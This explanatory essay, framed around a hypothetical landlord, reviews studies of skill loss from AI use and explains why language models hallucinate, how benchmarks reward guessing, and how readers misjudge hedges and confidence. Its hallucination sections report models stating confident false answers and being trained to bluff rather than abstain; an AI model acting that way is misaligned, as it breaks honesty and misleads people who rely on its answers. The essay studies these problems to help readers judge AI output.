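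The items are another weak point. All of them came from a pool of 49, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for differences in difficulty between items. If week 4 contained more convincing fabrications, the results would show a decline that had nothing to do with AI. The researchers had also removed six of the original 55 items because the chatbot judged them wrongly. Participants therefore never had a reason to reject its answer about whether an item was true, and the experiment can't show how people cope with an AI that makes mistakes.

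Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The 67 who remained may not be typical, since they sat through three such sessions. But the dropouts and exclusions don't explain why those 67 got worse, because the analysis compares each person with their own earlier results. The most serious gap, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that no group did the same task for a month without AI, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from the chatbot and how much from doing a repetitive task for pay.

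The researchers also sorted participants into types based on their written comments. About a quarter came to say that the AI was teaching them, and MIT News reports that these people felt they were improving while their performance declined. The types deserve little weight, because the paper uses the same participant and the same pair of quotations to illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".

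The landlord can use the same timing as this study and fix part of its design. She judges 25 answers before a session with the chatbot and 25 after it. On another day, she does the same before and after spending an hour with a printed guide to tenancy law. If her judgments get worse after both, she is probably just tired. She would have to repeat the comparison many times before trusting the result.

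### Programmers who met fewer errors

The people in the news study could already tell some fabrications from real news at the start, but the landlord knew no tenancy law when she began, so she had no skill to lose. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the term "never-skilling" for situations like hers, in which a novice never becomes good, and "deskilling" for experts who get worse.

Shen and Tamkin studied something close to this with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Twenty-nine of them had been coding for seven years or more, although The Next Web calls the group mostly junior. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full correct solution when asked, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without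 AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percent of the available points, though the paper reports 17 percent. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI users finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The quiz tested how well people understood the concepts, read code and found faults in it. The gap between the groups was widest on finding faults, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 26 people in each group, a repeat could easily give a different result. Their scores also don't show how often people caught real faults and how often they flagged correct code, so the people who used AI may have been less suspicious rather than less able to spot faults.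 That seems unlikely, since people asked to find a fault are already looking for one.

Their explanation is that people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some were typing slips, but others came from Trio itself. For instance, Python warns when a program creates a task that has to wait for something and then never waits for it. Fixing this requires understanding how waiting works, which the quiz tested. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment controlled who used AI, not how many errors they ran into, so it doesn't prove that participants learned more because of the errors.

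Screen recordings showed large differences among the AI users:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had all the code written | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
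| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. The people who used the assistant to find their errors scored lowest and were also the slowest. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score, so the effort has to go into understanding.

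The groups in the table are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the table shouldn't be read as advice. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that stronger or more motivated learners may prefer to ask for explanations. A struggling programmer is also more likely to ask for repeated repairs. Trials that assign people to receive either hints or full answers are better evidence.

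Access to AI doesn't always lower later scores. Fan cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those who had an AI assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a supervised test without it. Fan concludes that no one can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the experiments that measure unassisted performance are small and the data on everyday use don't include it.

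For the landlord, the equivalent of a programming error might be a draft notice that the housing office sends back because the dates don't work. If the chatbot writes all her notices, she may never get one back, which would save her some trouble but also give her little practice in recognizing a faulty notice.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

Even experts who learned their skill before AI existed may be at risk of losing it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an image-recognition system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. From then on, they used it on some days but not on others.

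The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

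*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that AI weakens doctors' unaided skill. One before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for such a claim, and this one has other problems. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar length of time. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37 percent of cases, which limits how well any adjustment could correct for differences between the patients. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

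On days when the system was on, doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived. This makes a change in the patients more plausible. If AI had weakened only the doctors' unaided work, we would expect their detection rate with AI to be at least as high as before, whereas patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' own performance, and that earlier trials may have found a benefit from AI partly because doctors in the comparison groups had declined in the same way. The drop with AI was also small enough to be chance, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

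The biggest drops came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Unusually high results tend to fall back toward average whatever happens in between, as the researchers acknowledge. The doctors also knew when the system was off.

The measure also can't separate skill from suspicion, because it would fall whether doctors became less able to recognise an adenoma or less inclined to look closely. Like the landlord's caught errors, it counts only the examinations that found something. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, and the study doesn't count the harmless spots they stopped to examine. In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a third possibility, that doctors with a reliable detector shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They don't consider this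 harmful in itself, provided that hospitals maintain the skills doctors need when the system fails. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

A later trial with a better design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on 13 Norwegian doctors. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the trial measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had AI, and was 36.3 percent afterwards. The difference between before and after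 was not statistically significant in either group.

This doesn't quite contradict the Polish result, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any weakening might last only while the AI is in use. That would also fit the news study, where the clear decline appeared straight after AI use, though neither study establishes this. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors averaged about 17 months between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed only a few examinations at the end.

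In another long-running colonoscopy study, detection without AI held steady over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that learning over such a long period makes these results hard to interpret too.

Several of the letter writers recommend regular work with the AI off, even though the evidence of harm is unsettled. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with the system on can't hide a decline in what doctors can do alone. The landlord's test with 50 answers likewise measures what she can do alone, as long as she takes it before she opens the chatbot.

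## Know why a model does not say when its knowledge runs out

The invented landlord would need much less skill at spotting errors if her chatbot had said "I don't know" when she asked about the deposit deadline. It answered 45 days instead because of how models learn from text and how developers score them afterwards.

### How the form outlasts the facts

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage developers call pretraining. The training procedure runs the model through an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjusts it to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Suppose thousands of those documents, covering many cities, discuss the return of deposits. From all of them, the model learns that such a sentence mentions a landlord, a tenant and a number of days, and that the number is usually something like 14, 30 or 45. But it can learn that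 the number is 21 in the landlord's own city only from documents about that city, and the collection may contain just two of those.

When the model reaches the number in its answer to her, it has ample evidence that a number of days comes next but hardly any about which number. A likely-looking number still gets a higher probability than an admission of ignorance, because people who write about deposit deadlines usually know them. In saturation, the model keeps writing fluently after its knowledge runs out, because it learned the phrasing from thousands of documents but the number from only two.

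Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they revised for the journal *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials don't match. Each model either had no access to web search or didn't use it. All three answers have the form of an expanded abbreviation but show no knowledge of what PGGB stands for.

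### Why rare facts lead to errors

The mathematical argument starts from a task that is easier than writing, namely looking at a finished statement and judging whether it is valid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Imagine giving this checker a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

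error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in checking − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. For a person's birthday it is tiny, because only one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text at the cut-off, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If the model has had no chance to learn a fact, it can only guess when checking statements about it. Its error rate in checking is then near one half, so its error rate in writing comes out near 1.

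Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from documents that state them. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model is missing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one she saw of their species, about one in five of the next birds will belong to a species new to her. In the same way, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues say a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports this relationship.

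The theory fits the landlord's deadline less well than a birthday. The exact result subtracts 2 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers from the guarantee. That is about half a percentage point for a birthday but 20 points for a deadline with ten plausible wrong values, which leaves no guarantee in the example. The proof also assumes that right answers are random, but deadlines cluster around a few common numbers. This makes a lucky guess more likely, but it also makes a model more likely to guess a common wrong number like 45.

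Training text can be misleading as well as sparse. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on a 2024 version of the argument, points out that this version had no independent notion of truth. A "fact" was anything that belonged to the kind of text the model learned from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating for producing a true sentence that wasn't in Wikipedia. The later versions separate valid statements from errors, but they assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above their minimum.

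Rarity doesn't explain every case either. Authors mention their publications in many places, so references should be easy to learn, yet invented references have long been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse at storing titles than databases are.

False answers are still avoidable. A model that replied "I don't know" wherever its training gave it too little support would make no such errors. It would have a large δ because its answers would no longer resemble its training text, but a chatbot doesn't need that resemblance. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's article about the research, also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. After pretraining, developers train their models further, partly to remove false answers, so the fact that so many remain needs an explanation.

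### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and takes off k points for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + k) is greater than k, which means

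p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 |

With no penalty, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right beats an honest "I don't know". (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

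The landlord's penalty is far higher than those in the table. Suppose a correct deadline from the chatbot saves her two minutes of looking it up on the city's website, while acting on a wrong one leads to four hours of letters and apologies. Then k is 120, and she would want an answer only if it had more than a 99 percent chance of being right. For the meaning of an abbreviation in a newsletter, k might be close to 0. The model usually can't determine which case applies.

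Most benchmarks set k at 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions give a fair answer with factual errors a 5 or 6, and an answer that doesn't help the user a 3 or 4, which is the score "I don't know" would probably get.

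Two OpenAI models show how much this grading hides. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gives nearly four times as many false answers. When the instructions made clear that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and slightly overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2 percent under the same instructions. So the two models have about the same knowledge but differ in how often they guess when they lack an answer.

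Simple arithmetic shows that benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues also claim that this reward is the main reason false answers persist. That is a claim about how companies work, and they support it with reasoning rather than an experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes. It is plausible, since companies advertise benchmark scores and use them to choose between versions of a model. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which scores lower on accuracy because it abstains, so benchmark scores can't be the only factor in what companies release.

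### What happens to the model's confidence

A model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and after pretraining these probabilities can be well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

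Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that get a high reward. In the best-known form, people compare pairs of answers and the reward is based on their preferences. If the landlord were comparing "45 days" with "I'm not sure, check the ordinance", she might well choose "45 days" because she can't tell that it is wrong. Thousands of such choices would train a model to sound sure.

Rewarding right answers can damage a model's calibration even if nobody prefers a confident tone. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent, and both numbers are accurate. If it picks in proportion to those probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60 percent of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100 percent, although A is still only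 60 percent likely to be right.

The GPT-4 plots can't show which of these effects was at work, or how much each contributed. They also cover only one model from 2023, answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning also improves accuracy by making models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

#### Where the signal goes

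A model's probabilities don't appear in its text, even when they are well calibrated. Suppose the landlord's chatbot gave 45 days a probability of 40 percent, 30 days 35 percent and 21 days 25 percent. The program picks one, prints it and discards the rest. "The deadline is 45 days" looks the same whether the number had a probability of 40 percent or 99 percent.

The probabilities would be awkward to show even if a company wanted to. The model assigns them to words rather than to claims, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Its probability is split among wordings such as "21 days", "three weeks" and "the 21st day after the tenant leaves", and a long answer contains many claims. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a reliable measure of uncertainty is harder to compute for a language model than for earlier predictive systems.

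There is nevertheless evidence that models have usable information about what they know. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others as an example of research in which a model's internal activity, and its replies to questions about its own answers, helped predict whether those answers were right. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA also support this. It got about 43 percent of the questions it chose to answer right. When it had to guess, it answered another 62 percent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 points, so only about 9 percent of the extra guesses were right. This estimate is rough because the instructions may also have changed answers it would have given anyway. But the difference between 43 and 9 percent is large enough to show that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

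Whether such information reaches the user can depend on the wording of the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested small open models, including versions of Gemma 3, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on terms and entities that don't exist. The models invented an answer 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a made-up concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning assumes the concept exists, and a model that accepts this assumption is already past the point where it might have objected. The lower error rate may make the models look slightly better than they are, because a model that answered "no" to every question about existence would get a perfect score.

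If the landlord asks what her city's rule on pet deposits requires, her question may lead the model to invent one. She would do better to ask first whether the city has such a rule, though she would still need to check a "yes".

Models can put their confidence into words if someone asks, but those words are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models example answers containing phrases such as "I think" and "I am 100% sure", then had them answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages using similar phrases. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was wrong 15 percent of the time when it used a phrase of near-absolute certainty, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. Two Llama 3.1 models from July 2024 were wrong 39 and 49 percent of the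 time when they used such phrases, and they were about as accurate when they sounded doubtful as when they sounded sure.

Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this overconfidence comes partly from people's preference for certain-sounding answers and partly from the text of online forums. They also note that models rarely express confidence unless prompted. In ordinary use, then, the landlord will mostly see plain statements, which readers tend to rely on even more than emphatic ones.

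### What reduces false answers, and what it costs

One remedy is to ask the same question twice. This makes use of the discarded probabilities, because a model that is unsure will often give different answers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They later tested this idea on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the result was "I don't know". The shares of wrong answers here come from subtracting the scores that Kalai and colleagues publish, so they are rounded:

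| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points and takes three steps instead of one. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it, but if a wrong answer loses even one point, the check raises the score of every model in the table.

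The landlord can run a version of it herself by asking the same question in two separate conversations. If the answers differ, she has to look the deadline up. If they agree, she has learned less, because a quarter of GPT-5's answers that passed the check were still wrong. A model that has learned a strong pattern from other cities will give 45 days every time.

Telling a model about the penalty also helps somewhat. Kalai and colleagues added a sentence to each question explaining how much credit the model would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalizing errors. With a penalty equivalent to 1 point, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, with smaller gains for the other two. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the stated stakes went up, but they still didn't abstain enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points,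 all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. An instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 90 percent sure" is worth including, but the landlord shouldn't treat the answers that follow it as 90 percent reliable.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the penalties for wrong answers in their instructions, as some human exams do. The same model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. The researchers acknowledge the proposal's main weakness, which is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot.

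Another approach is to have the model give a confidence figure with each answer and to make the reward depend on that figure. The Brier score from the landlord's calibration test works for this. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of c, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Lower is better, and the value is lowest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 50 percent, reporting 50 percent gives 0.25 and reporting 90 percent gives 0.41. A training reward built this way removes the advantage of bluffing.

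It can't supply missing knowledge, though, and calibration alone is a poor target. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, attach 0 percent confidence to each and be perfectly calibrated. The reward therefore has to count right answers too. Most models were also badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, when Kalai and colleagues looked at it in mid-2025. Their calibration errors were above 70 percent, and none of the reported accuracies reached 30 percent.

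Teaching a model missing facts through simple further training can reduce false answers at first and then increase them, according to a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, which Kalai and colleagues cite. Letting the model search the web is more promising for something like a city ordinance, because the model can use a document it finds even if that document was rare in its training text. The landlord still has to check that the model searched and found the right city's page.

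Any of these remedies can also go too far. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.8 percent of cases. Llama abstained far more often, so it hallucinated on 30 percent, compared with Gemma's 58.7 percent. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a serious limit on their usefulness. It recommends that a model that abstains also explain where the user could find the answer. For the landlord, "I don't know, but the city's housing office publishes the ordinance" would have been nearly as useful as the right number.

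A model that abstains often isn't necessarily abstaining on the right questions. In *PhantomBench*, models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so some of what looks like knowing their limits may be general caution.

### How often current models abstain

The most recent independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark, launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, so k is 1 in the notation above. *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

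The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A rate of 88 percent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time and abstained or gave a partial answer the other 12 percent. The name is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false.

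That was the rate for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which also gives 81 percent for GPT-5.1 and 64 percent for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 standings list GPT-5.5 with 57 percent accuracy and a net score of 20, which implies that it answered 37 percent of the questions wrongly and had a rate of about 86 percent.

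By October 2026 some models had much lower rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops the questions that had become too easy, reports 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies a rate of roughly 70 percent. The two versions of the benchmark aren't strictly comparable, but questions that nearly every model answers correctly hardly affect this rate, so removing them can't explain a fall from 88 percent to 11 or less between two generations of Gemini.

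The published scores allow a fuller comparison of two of these models, with some rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Someone who will check every answer anyway might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, because it gives the right one more often. Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and the landlord's wrong deadlines did far more harm than that. But one benchmark is weak evidence of how well either model knows a particular city's rules, and Artificial Analysis found that models' performance varied by field.

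A model can also easily get a low rate without being useful. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0. On the original version, the lowest rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't contain much knowledge. Argon had a low rate of 4 percent, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it can have answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

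The scoring that Kalai and colleagues ask for is becoming more common. Version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis' overall index of model intelligence included AA-Omniscience among its ten tests. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's own tests of the model, uses a net score that takes off a point for every error.

#### Does reasoning training help?

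Training also rewards many current models for working through a problem in writing before they answer. This helps when the answer can be worked out. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues think V3 failed partly because models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count without spelling out the word.

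A deposit deadline is different, because a model can't work it out by reasoning. On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra's net score went from 44 to 43 when its reasoning effort was raised above "high", so the extra effort didn't help. Reasoning training could even make the problem worse if it rewards only correct final answers, since that is grading with k at 0.

Reasoning models differ in how readily they admit ignorance. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but one gave false answers to 77 percent of the SimpleQA questions and the other to 21 percent. The four models that scored below zero under heavy penalties were also reasoning models. None of these results compares the same model before and after reasoning training, so they can't isolate its effect. The landlord can't infer from a long chain of reasoning that the model would have stopped if it hadn't known the deadline.

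## Judge which features of an answer say anything about its truth

A chatbot seldom tells readers when it doesn't know something, but they take other features of its answers as clues, such as how sure an answer sounds, how long it is, and whether it comes with reasons, links or a percentage. A feature like this helps the hypothetical landlord judge an answer only if it is more common in true answers than in false ones. If 90 percent of her chatbot's true answers sound certain, and so do 90 percent of its false ones, the certain tone is no evidence of accuracy. It may still persuade her, so each feature's link with accuracy has to be judged separately from its effect on readers.

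### What models know and what readers think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its readers. Of 301 people in the United States, some judged answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty. The rest judged answers to trivia questions by GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

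The researchers also measured the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for models and for people who read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
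|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers, who were only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying those answers. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, those who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at this than the others.

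Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. That result is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 percent of these questions right, and readers couldn't have known they were so hard. This doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

#### Length and tone

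The researchers varied the length and expressed confidence of the answers they showed to a further 179 of the 301 people. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version had about 9, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest version.

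This shows how length affects readers, but it doesn't show whether a model is right more often when it writes a long answer without being asked to. Still, a small change in the instructions tripled the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, so length probably isn't a reliable sign of knowledge.

Expressed confidence also strongly affected trust. People trusted answers with "I am not sure" least, those with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those with "I am sure" most, although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence. The researchers then simulated an honest chatbot by keeping only the judgments in which the phrase matched that confidence. In this subset, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

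Readers can make good use of honest wording. But they had followed the randomly assigned wording just as readily, so the improvement came from the wording itself rather than from reading the explanation more closely.

Matching the wording also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one, but the landlord, unlike these participants, can ring the housing office.

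### Hedges and percentages

English speakers react strongly to small differences in first-person wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between the rates mean little, but the overall pattern is far too large to be chance.

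The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues, whose work on confident wrong answers is described in the previous section, also tested three groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages.

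People relied on strongly worded replies 66 percent of the time in English and 79 percent in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese, where hedging is more customary. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, using weak wording in 59 percent of its replies in the earlier test. The extra hedges therefore didn't protect Japanese readers as much as an English speaker might expect.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer from GPT-4o at 7.5 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Japanese. They multiplied the share of its confident answers that were wrong by the share of confident answers that people relied on. These estimates are rough because the error rates came from academic multiple-choice questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

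#### Can a reader learn what a model's hedges mean?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90 percent confident, a regular user could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 question sets. They told each model to hedge when uncertain, estimated its confidence in each sentence, and averaged the estimates for each hedging phrase.

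With GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, but by 26 points on a different kind of task. A user who learned the meaning of GPT-5's "probably" from history questions could therefore badly misread it in an answer about law.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looked more stable, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all expressed similar confidence. That confidence typically varied by only about 8 percent of its average, or roughly 6 points if the average was 80 percent. Phrases that mean nearly the same thing will carry over well to new tasks, but a reader learns little from which one the model uses.

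Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. The correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether these models hedge at all is probably a better guide to their confidence than which hedge they use, though that confidence can be misplaced.

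The landlord should treat any hedge about a deadline as a reason to check the deadline. She shouldn't spend time deciding whether "likely" is safer than "probably", or assume a deadline is correct because it's stated without a hedge.

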